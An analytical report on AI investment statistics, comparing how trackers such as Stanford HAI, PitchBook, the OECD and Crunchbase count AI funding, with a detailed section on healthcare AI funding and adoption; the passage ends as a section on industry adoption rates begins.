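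Also, little of this money would probably have gone to healthcare or finance startups otherwise. Zabelin notes that Microsoft and Amazon joined some of the largest rounds to secure access to the models and influence their development. A company with those aims has little reason to invest the same billions in software for clinics. The argument is weaker for ordinary venture funds, which have limited money and must choose where to invest it.

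The best evidence for the first explanation is the number of deals. In the year to June 2025, deals fell by 26% for AI in both healthcare and financial services, and by 13% for horizontal platforms. In the first quarter of 2026, vertical applications had their fewest deals since 2018. Late reporting makes recent counts too low, but probably not by enough to explain the whole decline. Fewer, larger deals mean that some founders who could have raised money in 2022 now can't.

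Even this evidence is ambiguous, because the second explanation also predicts fewer deals. If one general-purpose model can replace ten specialized products, investors have fewer specialized companies to fund.

The median valuation in early-stage rounds rose from $40 million in 2024 to $55 million in the first half of 2025. This is some evidence that investors have not lost interest in vertical applications, since they would probably pay less for shares in those companies if they had. But the median may also have risen because investors became choosier and weaker companies stopped raising money.

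The second explanation also fits poorly with the size of funding rounds. If startups can rent models instead of training them, they should need less money to start. Yet the median seed round for a vertical application rose from $2.5 million in 2023 to $3.5 million in the first half of 2025, and the median early-stage round rose from $3.5 million to $9.3 million. Founders may be raising more than they need because investors are offering it, or spending the savings on sales staff, so round sizes alone can't show how much it costs to build a product.

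The first explanation looks weak for the period since 2023, at least as an account of total funding. The second is probably true in part, but funding databases are poorly suited to testing it because they don't record use.

The most useful missing figure is model developers' revenue by customer industry, which would show how much healthcare's share of investment depends on counting those developers separately. Stanford HAI puts annualized revenue in early 2026 at about $25 billion for OpenAI and $19 billion for Anthropic, but doesn't break it down by industry. If health organizations and the startups serving them accounted for 5% of model developers' revenue (an invented figure), assigning healthcare 5% of the $143.2 billion in infrastructure funding would add $7.2 billion to its total and raise its share of private investment from 7.9% to 10%.

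Better labels for startups would help too. Mehra's presentation recommended separating them into companies that produce new AI, companies that apply it, and companies that only mention it in their descriptions. If the second explanation is right, companies that produce AI should be disappearing from healthcare and finance while those that apply it multiply, and newer companies should need less capital than older ones did to reach, say, $10 million in yearly sales.

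Data on use would be the strongest test of the two explanations. If hospitals used more AI each year, much of it built on general-purpose models, while funding for specialized health AI companies stagnated, that would favor the second explanation. If funding and use both stagnated, and promising health startups were closing for lack of money, the first would be much more plausible.

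## Why do trackers report different totals for the same year?

Published totals for investment in AI companies in 2025 range from $211 billion to $344.7 billion. Estimates of AI's share of all venture capital vary even more, from just over a quarter to 61%. Trackers disagree about which deals to count and which companies to call AI companies, and they take their figures from databases that keep changing.

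The table compares the main figures, in billions of dollars. PitchBook's world total comes from GamesBeat's *Global VC deals grew in 2025, thanks to AI investments*, which puts AI at 52.7% of $512 billion. Its US total comes from *Venture Monitor Q4 2025* (2026), a quarterly report it produces with the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the American trade body. Crunchbase's figures come from TechBriefly's *Mega deals dominate AI landscape with $163 billion in 2025* (2026) and the news site TechRound. The last two rows use CB Insights' *State of Venture 2025* (2026) and *Global Venture Capital Outlook* (2026), a web page by the consultancy Bain & Company.

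| Source | AI investment, 2025 | Part in US companies | All venture capital | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI (Quid) | 344.7 | 285.9 | – | – |
| PitchBook | about 270 | 222 | 512 | 53% |
| OECD (Preqin) | 258.7 | 194 | 427 | 61% |
| Crunchbase | 211 | 166 | about 428 | 49% |
| CB Insights | about 225 | – | 469 | 48% |
| Bain | – | – | – | over 25% |

The OECD reports a higher AI share of venture capital than PitchBook, even though it counts less AI investment, because its total for all venture capital is $85 billion lower. Dividing the OECD's AI figure by PitchBook's total gives 51%, close to PitchBook's own share.

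Bain's share is much lower than the others, even though its figure for all venture funding in the fourth quarter, about $141 billion, is close to the $138.1 billion in KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q4 2025* (2026). Bain must therefore be counting far fewer companies as AI companies. It mentions robotics, semiconductors and AI as separate sectors, so it may leave out a maker of AI-driven robots that PitchBook would include. A quarter of PitchBook's total would be $128 billion, about half of what PitchBook counts as AI.

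### Which deals count

Most of the difference is in the totals for American companies. Stanford HAI's world total is $134 billion above Crunchbase's, and $120 billion of that gap is in the US. Compared with the OECD, Stanford HAI counts $92 billion more for US companies and $6 billion less for the rest of the world. Patchy coverage of startups in countries such as India or Brazil therefore can't explain much of the difference.

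Stanford HAI reports the highest total from the fewest deals, so the extra money must be in large deals, not small ones. It lists 5,505 private investment events for 2025. Dividing the OECD's total by its average deal size gives about 7,200 deals, and PitchBook-NVCA counted 5,793 in the US alone.

Much of the $75 billion gap between Stanford HAI and PitchBook is probably private equity, which Stanford HAI includes and the other trackers mostly leave out. State figures support this. Stanford HAI counts $218 billion of private investment in Californian AI companies in 2025, while NVCA (2026) counts $191.2 billion of venture capital for Californian companies of every kind. In Colorado, the figures are $19 billion for AI companies and $7.6 billion of venture capital for all companies. At least $38 billion of the investment Stanford HAI counts in those two states, about half of the gap, is therefore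 not venture capital as defined by PitchBook, which supplies NVCA's data.

This estimate is rough because two trackers may place the same company in different states. NVCA also used a later version of PitchBook's data, which probably no longer included a $15 billion Californian deal. Without that deal, the minimum falls to $23 billion, which is still a large part of the gap.

Investments by other companies are harder to reconcile. PitchBook treats direct share purchases by corporations as venture deals, so it counted the $14.3 billion that Meta paid for 49% of Scale AI. Stanford HAI would class that purchase as a minority stake, which it excludes from private investment. If Quid applied that rule, Stanford HAI's $344.7 billion leaves out one of the year's largest deals, and private equity or something else must explain an even bigger gap between the trackers' totals.

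How a tracker counts hedge funds, sovereign wealth funds, corporations and other non-traditional investors affects its total more than it used to. NVCA reports that these investors took part in about 30% of US venture deals in 2025, and that those deals made up 83% of the money invested. Deals that they led or funded alone came to $148 billion. If a tracker put even a third of that in another category, its venture total would be about $50 billion lower.

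Three other differences in method have smaller effects:

- Stanford HAI leaves out companies that have raised $1.5 million or less since 2013. It would take almost 7,000 such companies, each raising the maximum in one year, to add $10 billion. The rule also lowers Stanford HAI's total, which is already the highest.
- Stanford HAI has no amount for 324 of its 2025 deals. At the OECD's median of $5 million each, they would add $1.6 billion. At Stanford HAI's average of $66.5 million they would add about $22 billion, but companies tend to announce the size of large rounds, so the lower figure is more realistic.
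- The OECD took its data from Preqin on January 9, 2026, and KPMG took PitchBook's on January 19. Crunchbase's total for all venture capital in 2025 rose from about $428 billion in January to $440 billion in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (2026). If its AI figure rose in proportion, half a year of late reports added about $6 billion.

The OECD's total for AI investment is $48 billion higher than Crunchbase's. Mega deals, those of $100 million or more, make up 73% of the OECD's total and 77% of Crunchbase's. The OECD counts about $70 billion in smaller deals, compared with $48 billion for Crunchbase. Smaller deals therefore account for nearly half of the gap between the totals, which suggests that the OECD counts more companies as AI companies.

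### Which companies count as AI

A tracker can put several labels on one company. In its list of large private companies, PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor Q2 2026* (2026) labels Stripe (payments), Rippling (payroll) and Polymarket (a site where people bet on future events) as AI. All three presumably use machine learning somewhere, but so do most software companies of their size.

Polymarket's label matters because the company raised $2 billion in late 2025, and KPMG lists that round among the quarter's big AI deals. PitchBook apparently doesn't label Kalshi, a rival in nearly the same business, as AI. PitchBook-NVCA list seven US rounds of $1 billion or more in the second quarter of 2026 and write that five were for AI companies. The other two were probably for Kalshi and MiRus, which makes medical devices.

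Sector totals also cannot be added together, because the labels overlap. NVCA reports $222 billion for AI and $166.6 billion for software in 2025. Together these exceed the $320 billion it counts for all US venture capital, because most AI companies are also software companies. CB Insights reports $40.7 billion for robotics companies in 2025, excluding OpenAI and Anthropic, which evidently would otherwise have met its definition of a robotics company.

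The OECD warns that the AI concepts its classification algorithm recognizes may change, so two versions of its data may not be comparable. The AI label can also become too common to be useful, and Rock Health has dropped its separate AI category for digital health.

Some companies are labelled as AI companies because they mislead people about their technology, a practice lawyers call "AI washing". Nate, an American shopping app company, told investors that its AI could complete purchases on any website without human help. In April 2025 US prosecutors charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with fraud, alleging that the automation rate was effectively zero and that workers in the Philippines had been entering the orders by hand. Nate had raised more than $40 million, and any tracker that searches company descriptions for "AI" would have counted all of it.

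About 85 frauds of that size in one year would inflate Stanford HAI's total by 1%. The vagueness of the term "AI" probably has a much larger effect than fraud. For example, a company that adds a chatbot to its accounting software can truthfully advertise AI.

### Generative AI

Stanford HAI counts $170.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2025, nearly five times the OECD's $35.3 billion. Their totals for all AI differ by only a third, so nearly all of this gap must come from how they define generative AI.

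The OECD's figure for generative AI is clearly too low, given what the term usually means. OpenAI alone raised $40 billion in one round that year, so the OECD must have left out some or all of that money. Perhaps the OECD's software labels a company as generative AI only if certain words appear in Preqin's description, and the description of a large model developer may be too general to include them.

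Stanford HAI's figure may be too high because it covers whole companies, and by 2025 a data company or a maker of design software could reasonably describe itself as a generative AI company. Crunchbase has a narrower category for companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. TechBriefly reports that these companies attracted 40% of AI investment, or about $84 billion. That figure is the best of the three for measuring what model developers raised.

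### Did 2025 beat the 2021 peak?

Stanford HAI's figure for private investment in AI in 2025 is 2.4 times its figure for 2021, but the OECD's figures for the two years are almost equal. The OECD's 2021 total of $257.3 billion is 77% higher than Stanford HAI's $145.4 billion, while its 2025 total is 25% lower than Stanford HAI's.

A broad definition of AI would produce this pattern. In 2021 investors put money into delivery apps, online shops and vehicle companies, many of which relied on AI without advertising it. The OECD tries to include such companies, while Quid looks for companies that use AI terms to describe themselves. Far more companies began using those terms after ChatGPT came out. If a company added them to its website, Quid could then count its 2021 funding, but companies that closed in 2022 could not make that change.

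The OECD's total for all venture capital also fell unusually far, by 47% between 2021 and 2025. PitchBook's total, summed from the quarterly figures that KPMG publishes, fell by only 32%, from $753 billion to $512 billion. Late reports of small deals can't close a gap that large. Preqin more likely classes some of the giant recent rounds as something other than venture capital, though this is a guess.

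PitchBook's figures for the US support Stanford HAI's. AI companies there raised $109.4 billion in 2021 and $222.1 billion in 2025, according to PitchBook-NVCA. AI investment in 2025 was probably about twice its 2021 level, though the OECD's figures are a good reason not to state the multiple to a decimal place.

### Revised totals

New editions of Stanford HAI's report often change the figures for earlier years. The table shows private investment for each year, in billions of dollars, as first reported in the following year's edition and as reported in the 2026 edition.

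| Year | First published | 2026 edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 93.5 | 145.4 | +55% |
| 2022 | 91.9 | 113.0 | +23% |
| 2023 | 96.0 | 104.3 | +9% |
| 2024 | 150.8 | 151.5 | under 1% |

The estimate of corporate investment for 2021 changed even more, from $176.5 billion in the 2022 edition to $360.7 billion now. The estimate for 2024 rose only slightly, from $252.3 billion in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) to $253.0 billion now.

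Late reports explain some of the increase, but 55% is too much for them alone, especially as they mostly concern small deals. Quid probably also changed which companies it counts. It is therefore hard to predict whether the 2025 figure will stay where it is or be much higher by 2030.

Combining figures from different editions of the same report can give a badly wrong trend. Comparing the 2021 figure in the 2022 edition with the 2022 figure in the 2023 edition gives a 2% fall in private investment, but the 2026 edition's figures for the same two years show a 22% fall.

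Trackers can also lower a year's total after publishing it. In January 2026 PitchBook-NVCA put US venture capital for 2025 at $339.4 billion. By July it had cut this to $319.2 billion, although it changed the figures for each of the four previous years by less than 2%. PitchBook's world total for AI also seems to have fallen, from about $270 billion to the $254.4 billion that Crowdfund Insider reports.

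One deal may account for most of the drop in both totals. The January edition listed a $15 billion round for Anthropic as the largest US deal of the fourth quarter, after Microsoft and Nvidia announced in November 2025 that they would invest up to that amount. Moving the deal out of 2025 would explain nearly all of the drop in the AI total and about three quarters of the drop in the US total.

NVCA's summary of its yearbook appears to mix the two versions of the figures. It reports that AI received $222 billion of a $320 billion total, or 65.4%, but $222 billion is 69% of $320 billion. The 65.4% is correct for the January figures. If Anthropic's $15 billion was removed from both the AI total and the overall total, AI received about $207 billion, which is still about 65%. In that case, only the $222 billion is out of date.

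An inflation adjustment can also look like a revision. Our World in Data's *Global external corporate deals involving AI companies, by type* (2026) shows Stanford HAI's series in 2021 dollars. US consumer prices rose by about 19% between 2021 and 2025, so $581.7 billion of corporate investment becomes roughly $490 billion.

### Pledges and circular financing

Anthropic's $65 billion round in the second quarter of 2026 included $15 billion that investors had already committed, according to PitchBook-NVCA, so only $50 billion was new. A tracker that counted the $15 billion when the investors announced it, and then counted the whole round, would count that money twice.

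Promises to spend can be even larger. In September 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over five years, starting in 2027. That averages $60 billion a year, while Stanford HAI puts OpenAI's annualized revenue in early 2026 at about $25 billion. OpenAI can pay only if its revenue grows quickly or investors keep supplying cash. Because the $300 billion is a commitment to future spending, it doesn't belong in a total for investment in 2025.

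In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, which uses the money to buy from the supplier. Suppose a cloud company invests $5 billion in a model developer, which then spends $5 billion on the cloud company's computing. Trackers record $5 billion of investment, and the cloud company reports $5 billion of revenue. The developer gets computing and the cloud company gets shares, but no outside customer has paid for anything. Citing both the investment and the revenue as signs of demand for AI counts the same $5 billion twice.

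Under a November 2025 deal, Microsoft and Nvidia would invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips. The arrangement was only partly circular because Anthropic also has its own paying customers.

NVCA cites industry estimates that as much as 30% of AI deal value involves some version of this structure. It doesn't give the method behind them, and "some version" could include deals in which only a small part of the money returns to the investor. Even without that 30%, AI would still account for most American venture capital in 2025. Subtracting it from both AI investment and the total in the January figures leaves AI with $155 billion out of $273 billion, or 57%.

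The larger concern is that the companies involved could get into trouble together. If the model developer's growth disappoints, its supplier loses both a major customer and the value of its shares in the developer. In its November 2026 Financial Stability Report, the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that this makes stress in one area more likely to spread, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026).

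Figures for corporate venture capital are a poor guide to how much suppliers invest. KPMG reports $286.9 billion worldwide in 2025 but notes that this is the full value of every round in which a corporate investor took part. The startup Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion from Nvidia, venture firms and others, and all of it counts as corporate venture capital, however much Nvidia contributed.

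### Spending that none of the trackers count

All of these totals leave out what companies and governments spend on their own AI. The OECD cites an experimental estimate for the European Union of as much as €294 billion for 2023. The estimate measures capital formation, the national accounts term for spending on assets that last more than a year, such as software, databases and computers. If a German carmaker pays its own engineers to build an inspection system, their wages can count.

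The OECD describes this sum, €294 billion, as about 2.4 times the world's AI venture capital that year ($123.6 billion). It seems to have calculated the ratio without converting euros to dollars. At the 2023 exchange rate of about $1.08 to the euro, the sum was $318 billion, or 2.6 times as much. The correction is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate, since statisticians have to decide how much of a company's software spending is related to AI.

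European Union companies received $15.8 billion of AI venture capital in 2025. Even if actual capital formation were only a quarter of the estimate, it would still be five times that amount. Europe's small share of venture capital is therefore weak evidence that its companies spend little on AI, though it is good evidence that Europe has few large AI startups.

Public money is also missing from private investment totals, most importantly money from China's guidance funds. These funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies, about a fifth of the $912 billion they put into all industries. Adding this to private investment gives only a rough total, because guidance funds often invest through private venture funds, whose deals Quid may already record. According to Stanford HAI, China also announced a state fund for AI and other advanced technologies in March 2025, with a planned size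 of $138 billion.

### Errors in published reports

Some differences are mistakes. Stanford HAI states that Google reported more than $150 billion of capital expenditure in 2025, but its parent company, Alphabet, gives about $91 billion in its annual report. Even Amazon, which spent the most, reported about $130 billion. The chart next to the claim covers five companies on a scale that runs to $400 billion, so it probably stacks their spending. Someone may have read the height of the stack as Google's own figure.

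PitchBook-NVCA reports that 0.05% of US deals accounted for half of deal value in 2025. That would be about eight deals averaging $21 billion each, but only OpenAI's round exceeded $20 billion that year. The intended figure may have been 0.5%, or about 80 deals.

News reports also introduce errors. SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook* (2026) calls 2022 the record year for venture capital worldwide, but in PitchBook's quarterly figures the 2021 total is more than $200 billion higher.

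None of these mistakes changes the overall picture of AI investment, but the first could seriously mislead someone researching Google. All three are easy to catch by comparing each claim with the company's accounts or with other numbers in the same data.

### How to read an investment figure

- Find out which tracker supplied the data and when, because two reports that agree may share a source.
- Check which countries and kinds of money the figure covers. The claim that AI took 65% of venture capital in 2025 is right for the United States in PitchBook's data, but the world figure is 53%.
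- Take both years of a growth rate from the same edition, preferably the latest. AI investment grew by 85% in 2025 according to Crunchbase and by 127.5% according to Stanford HAI, so "roughly doubled" is about as precise as the evidence allows.
- Recalculate without the largest deal. If the conclusion changes, it is a conclusion about one company.
- Before comparing industries, look up where the tracker puts companies that fit two categories, and check whether the categories add up to more than the total.
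- Treat "up to", "plans to" and "has committed" as signs that some of the money may never arrive, and check whether the investor also sells to the company.
- Give a range when the definition is open. For 2025, $211 billion to $270 billion is reasonable for venture capital in AI, and about $345 billion if private equity counts too.
- Don't use any of these figures as an estimate of everything the world spends on AI.

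## How much goes to AI in healthcare, and to which parts of it?

American digital health startups with AI at the core of their products raised about $7.7 billion in 2025. Counts that also include other countries and drug developers range from $20 billion to $27 billion for that year. Within digital health, the largest share goes to software that automates paperwork and other routine tasks in hospitals and medical practices.

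### Digital health funding in the United States

Rock Health, a venture fund and advisory firm, counts only startups based in the US. The table's figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Rock Health's *2025 year-end digital health funding overview*, and those for the first half of 2026 come from its *H1 2026 funding and market overview* (2026). The third-quarter figures are also Rock Health's, as reported in *Rock Health Q3 2026 Market Update* (Pennic, 2026).

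| Period | Funding ($ billion) | Deals | Median deal ($ million) | Share from mega deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10.5 | 509 | 10 | 22% |
| 2025 | 14.2 | 482 | 12 | 42% |
| First half of 2026 | 7.4 | 244 | 14 | 45% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.7 | 114 | – | – |

Funding rose by 35% in 2025, and practically all the growth came from mega deals, which are rounds of $100 million or more. Smaller rounds brought in $8.2 billion in both 2024 and 2025, and they kept the same pace in the first half of 2026, with $4.1 billion. Without the nine companies that raised the most in 2025, that year's total would have been lower than the 2024 total, which still includes 2024's largest deals.

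Digital health startups raised $11.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026, 12% more than the $9.9 billion that Fierce Healthcare's *Digital health leans on unlabeled rounds as front-runners mop up funds* (2025) reports for the same months of 2025. Funding for AI companies of all kinds grew much faster, with more than twice as much raised in those nine months as in all of 2025. Pennic projects $14.8 billion for digital health in 2026 by extending the average pace so far.

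Rock Health also revises its recent figures. Its *Q1 2026 funding overview* (2026) put first-quarter funding at $4.0 billion, and the mid-year edition raised that to $4.2 billion. The figure for the first quarter of 2025 stayed at $3.0 billion, so estimated year-over-year growth rose from 33% to 40%. Adding the same $0.2 billion to the second quarter of 2026, now at $3.2 billion, would erase its apparent fall from $3.4 billion a year earlier.

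### How much of it went to AI companies

Until the end of 2025, Rock Health labelled a startup "AI-enabled" if AI, machine learning or deep learning was a core part of its product. These startups closed half of digital health deals in 2025 and raised 54% of the funding, up from 37% in 2024. Their funding rose from about $3.9 billion to $7.7 billion, while funding for all other digital health startups fell from $6.6 billion to $6.5 billion. AI-enabled startups account for the whole increase in 2025, though some may have been ordinary software companies a year earlier and have since put AI at the center of their product.

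Rock Health found that the average deal was about 19% larger for AI-enabled companies than for other companies, and 61% larger at Series C.

It would be a mistake to read much into the 19% difference, because one deal has a large effect on it. Oura, which makes a ring that tracks sleep and heart rate, raised $900 million in October 2025, the largest digital health round since Rock Health began counting in 2011. The overview doesn't say whether Oura counts as AI-enabled. Leaving Oura out shrinks the difference to roughly 4% if it does and widens it to about 35% if it doesn't. AI companies also spend cash faster than their peers, so they may raise larger rounds partly because they need more money, and not only because investors prefer them.

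### What the money pays for

Clinical and non-clinical workflow software took 42% of digital health funding in the first three quarters of 2025, according to Rock Health's *Q3 digital health funding* (2025). Clinical workflow software helps with care tasks such as writing notes or looking up a treatment, while non-clinical software handles administration, including scheduling and billing. For the full year the share was 39%, or about $5.5 billion. It was lower because Oura's fourth-quarter funding round enlarged the total. Without that round, the full-year share would be close to 42%.

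Abridge, which sells ambient documentation to health systems, is one of the best-funded of these companies. It closed two mega deals within months of each other in 2025 and doubled its valuation. Documentation is an attractive first product because doctors write notes after nearly every visit, and a company that already drafts the notes can then sell software for related tasks, such as choosing billing codes. Rock Health says several large startups are expanding this way, partly by acquiring smaller ones, and expects their products to overlap with each other and with those of Epic, a leading supplier of electronic health records.

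OpenEvidence offers a search engine that answers doctors' medical questions from published research. It raised $250 million in early 2026, its third round in under a year, after its revenue passed $100 million. Investors had already increased its valuation sixfold during 2025. Other recent mega deals went to Aidoc, whose software flags urgent findings in medical scans, and to Qualified Health, which helps health systems introduce and supervise AI tools.

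Much of the money in billing goes into acquisitions, which venture capital totals leave out. In the first half of 2026, Thoreau Group, a private equity venture, agreed to pay $12 billion for control of Ensemble Health, which manages billing for hospitals. That is more than all the venture capital US digital health startups raised in the first nine months of the year. The price covers Ensemble's large existing service business, so it is weak evidence of what buyers would pay for the AI alone.

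Funding for consumer health has grown too. Fitness and wellness startups raised $2.0 billion in 2025 and moved from eighth to third place among Rock Health's product categories. Oura accounted for nearly half of that, but the category grew 13% even without it. In early 2026 Whoop, which makes a fitness band, raised $575 million.

When the same companies are grouped by illness, mental health has attracted the most money for seven years in a row. Weight management came second in the first half of 2026 because of demand for the new weight-loss drugs. Almost two thirds of the startups in these two fields sell directly to consumers, compared with 29% of all digital health companies that raised money.

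HSBC Innovation Banking's *2026 Mid-Year Healthcare Venture Report* (2026) counts $8.9 billion of investment in health technology in the first half of 2026. Software for running hospitals and practices received $3.3 billion, or 37%. Alternative care, such as virtual clinics, received $2.1 billion, and wellness received $1.2 billion. HSBC's categories differ from Rock Health's, but in both breakdowns tools for running hospitals and practices received more than any other group.

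Drug discovery mostly falls outside digital health, and its funding rounds can be much bigger. Isomorphic Labs, a London sister company of Google DeepMind that designs drugs with AI, raised $2.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Silicon Valley Bank's *Healthcare Industry Trends* (2026) counts the round as biopharma, a sector that raised $12.6 billion in the first half of the year. CB Insights counts it as digital health (Pennic, *CB Insights Q2 2026 State of Digital Health Report*, 2026). Rock Health excludes it because Isomorphic is neither American nor, by Rock Health's definition, a digital health company. Including it would have raised Rock Health's total for the quarter by two thirds.

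CB Insights found only 228 digital health deals that quarter, the fewest in over a decade, so the number of deals and the amount of money can move in opposite directions here as well. Totals can also mislead when they are identical, because trackers differ in scope. mHealthSpot's *Digital health funding hits $7.4B in Q1 2026* (2026) uses a broader tracker than Rock Health and gives $7.4 billion for one quarter, the same amount Rock Health gives for two.

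### Who invests

A few large venture firms take part in most of the biggest deals. Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst and Kleiner Perkins each joined at least five of the 26 digital health mega deals of 2025. Fierce Healthcare reports that firms of this size invested in nearly 80% of the mega deals in the first three quarters.

Funding rounds that include Andreessen Horowitz or General Catalyst tend to be larger at almost every stage. In 2025, Series A rounds with either firm averaged $24.1 million, against $18.9 million without them. From Series D onward, the gap was more than $90 million. Rock Health argues that these firms push up deal sizes because they expect their companies to use more capital. The firms may also choose companies that would have raised the most anyway, and the averages don't show how much each explanation contributes.

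Startups without such backers have a harder time. More than 600 digital health companies that last raised money in 2021 or 2022 seem to still be operating and have not been sold. Some may be profitable and not need more funding, but others probably can't find investors at close to their old valuations.

### Four trackers, one year

Each figure below is a measure of how much investors put into AI in healthcare in 2025, in billions of dollars. Rock Health's figure is 54% of its total.

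| Count | Amount | Countries | Includes drug developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock Health, AI-enabled digital health | 7.7 | United States | No |
| Stanford HAI, medical and healthcare | 11.8 | World | Separate categories |
| OECD, healthcare, drugs and biotechnology | 20 | World | Yes |
| Silicon Valley Bank, healthcare AI | 22 | US and Europe | Yes |
| Stanford HAI, adding pharmaceutical and biotech | 27.2 | World | Yes |

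Silicon Valley Bank, which lends to startups and their investors, publishes its own count of healthcare deals. News reports on its study give two different amounts for AI. *Despite overall declines, investors showed a continued strong interest in AI* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that AI made up almost half of healthcare investment in 2025, at more than $18 billion. But $18 billion is only about 38% of the bank's $46.8 billion total.

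Silicon Valley Bank's press release *AI investment accounted for nearly half of healthcare investment in 2025* (2026) gives AI's share as 46%, with "more than $18B invested so far". A preview of the study, posted online as Silicon Valley Bank's *医疗保健行业趋势2026年上半年报告* (2026), has AI investment "projected to hit $22B", which is about 46% of the full-year total. Given the words "so far", the $18 billion must be the amount the bank had counted when it collected its data, before the year ended. If AI's share was already 46%, total investment was then about $39 billion, which suggests a cutoff in the autumn. The $22 billion is therefore the better figure for the year, though it is a forecast.

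Another summary of the study contains a more serious error. Discoveries in Health Policy's *Life Science AI Reaches Half of Life Science Investment (SVB)* (2026) quotes a commentator who presents the bank's figures for four sectors as excluding AI deals: $21.6 billion for biopharma, $13.8 billion for health technology, $6.9 billion for devices and $4.3 billion for diagnostics and research tools. These add up to $46.6 billion, almost exactly the bank's total including AI. The total without AI would be only about $25 billion.

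Drug development explains the largest visible difference between the counts. Adding pharmaceutical and biotech companies to Stanford HAI's medical category more than doubles it, an increase of $15.4 billion. Similarly, even if all the bank's health technology investment had gone to AI companies, about $8 billion of the $22 billion would still have gone to AI in drugs, devices or diagnostics.

Geography matters less because US companies receive most AI investment, with 75% of all AI venture capital in the OECD's data and 83% of private AI investment in Stanford HAI's. If medical AI follows the same pattern, US companies received between $9 billion and $10 billion of Stanford HAI's $11.8 billion, which is within about $2 billion of Rock Health's figure. Stanford HAI also includes private equity, which could explain some of the remaining difference.

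The effect of the AI label is harder to measure but could be large. The bank counts more than the OECD even though it covers only the US and Europe, so it must be counting more companies as AI or as healthcare, or finding deals that Preqin missed. Rock Health's figure would have been at most $14.2 billion, instead of $7.7 billion, if it had labelled every digital health company as AI.

Healthcare investment totals also depend on how companies are classified. Silicon Valley Bank classes Whoop as a device maker, according to Telecare Aware's *Silicon Valley Bank’s take on H1 investment* (2026), while Rock Health counts it as digital health. Counting Whoop's $575 million as health technology would raise the bank's total for that category in the first half of 2026 by 8%.

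Totals that cover different deals can also agree by coincidence. Telecare Aware's *2025 healthcare investment off 12% versus 2024, with AI nearly half* gives the bank's 2025 figure for health technology as $13.9 billion, very close to Rock Health's $14.2 billion for digital health. But the bank includes Europe, leaves out deals of $2 million or less and counts at least some wearables elsewhere. PitchBook's *Q1 2026 Healthtech VC Trends* (Wright and George, 2026) puts the 2025 total at $16.5 billion.

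The 2025 figures suggest that about $8 billion in the US and $12 billion worldwide went to AI sold to hospitals, clinicians, insurers and patients. The range for AI in health including drug development is $20 billion to $27 billion, and there is no good reason to prefer either end.

### The end of the "AI deal"

Rock Health stopped reporting AI deals separately in the first quarter of 2026, saying AI had become so common in digital health that the label no longer distinguished one company or strategy from another. It argues that investors and buyers now ask what a company has that AI alone can't provide.

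The label had always depended on how companies presented themselves. Rock Health assumed that all startups used AI somewhere in their work, so it counted only those for which AI was publicly a core part of the product. Two mega deals from early 2026 show how awkward that test had become. Talkiatry, which raised $210 million, is a large employer of psychiatrists. eMed, which raised $200 million, runs a telehealth service for weight-loss drugs and plans to spend some of the money on AI agents.

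Rock Health's series on AI's share therefore ends at 54% and can't be extended with the 2026 totals. Counting all digital health funding as AI funding from 2026 onward would make AI funding appear to rise 92%, from $7.7 billion to a projected $14.8 billion, in a year when total digital health funding is on course to grow by 4%. A tracker that keeps the AI label has the same problem more gradually, because AI's share climbs toward 100% as more companies qualify, and the AI series becomes indistinguishable from the total.

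Tracking investment by product would work better. The amounts going to ambient documentation, scan-reading software or billing tools can be compared from year to year, whether or not the sellers advertise AI. Such a series would still need stable rules about which deals to include. Silicon Valley Bank's January study estimated 2,517 healthcare deals for 2025, but the half-year figures in its August edition add up to 1,504. Between the same two editions, its figure for the money healthcare venture funds raised in 2025 rose from $7 billion to $16 billion. Differences that large suggest that the bank changed its definitions.

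### What hospitals and insurers spend

None of these figures measures what hospitals and insurers pay for AI. Few of these organizations publish the amount, and many would struggle to calculate it.

Suppose a hospital group pays Wrenfield, the invented documentation company, $2 million a year and spends another $1 million a year on a team to connect and check the software. Its $40 million contract with its health records supplier now also includes AI that drafts replies to patients' messages, which has no separate price. The group could reasonably say it spends $2 million or $3 million on AI, or add a guess at the value of the drafting feature. An insurer whose own staff build models to review claims would similarly have to decide how much of their wages to count. A national estimate scaled up from a few dozen such answers could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

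Adding up the sellers' revenue avoids the survey but introduces other errors. Wrenfield pays a model developer for every note it drafts, so counting both companies' sales counts some of the hospital's money twice. Some revenue also comes from outside healthcare buyers. Silicon Valley Bank attributes OpenEvidence's popularity with doctors to a service funded by advertising, so a hospital's doctors can use it heavily while the hospital spends nothing.

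Prices may also be temporarily low. Rock Health notes that large model developers are willing to subsidize AI to win customers, as Uber once did with rides. If so, current spending understates what the same use would cost at full price. As Epic and others make it easier for hospitals to build their own AI agents, more of the cost will shift to hospital payrolls, which vendors' sales figures don't include.

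## How does healthcare compare with finance and other industries in using AI?

American healthcare employers are slightly more likely to use AI than employers in general, and much less likely than those in finance. In a Census Bureau survey that closed on May 3, 2026, 21.9% of businesses in health care and social assistance said they had used AI in the previous two weeks. The rate was 19.8% for all businesses and 33.9% in finance and insurance. Yet healthcare AI companies raised about three times as much private investment in 2025 as AI companies in finance.

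### The ranking of industries

These rates come from BTOS, the Census Bureau's survey of employers, which runs every two weeks. The rates for finance, information, retail and all businesses are from the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*. The healthcare rate is from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by a consultant who tabulates the bureau's data and sells AI services to healthcare organizations. The bureau dates the survey May 3, the last day of collection, while Kent Applied dates the same survey April 19, the last day of the two weeks firms reported on.

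The table also includes earlier figures from *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff note. The late-2025 column averages four BTOS surveys. The last column comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, in which 5,000 to 6,000 people report each quarter whether they use generative AI for their job. All figures are percentages. Healthcare's 20% is an average of Kent Applied's figures, and the two manufacturing figures are calculated from Allen's growth rates.

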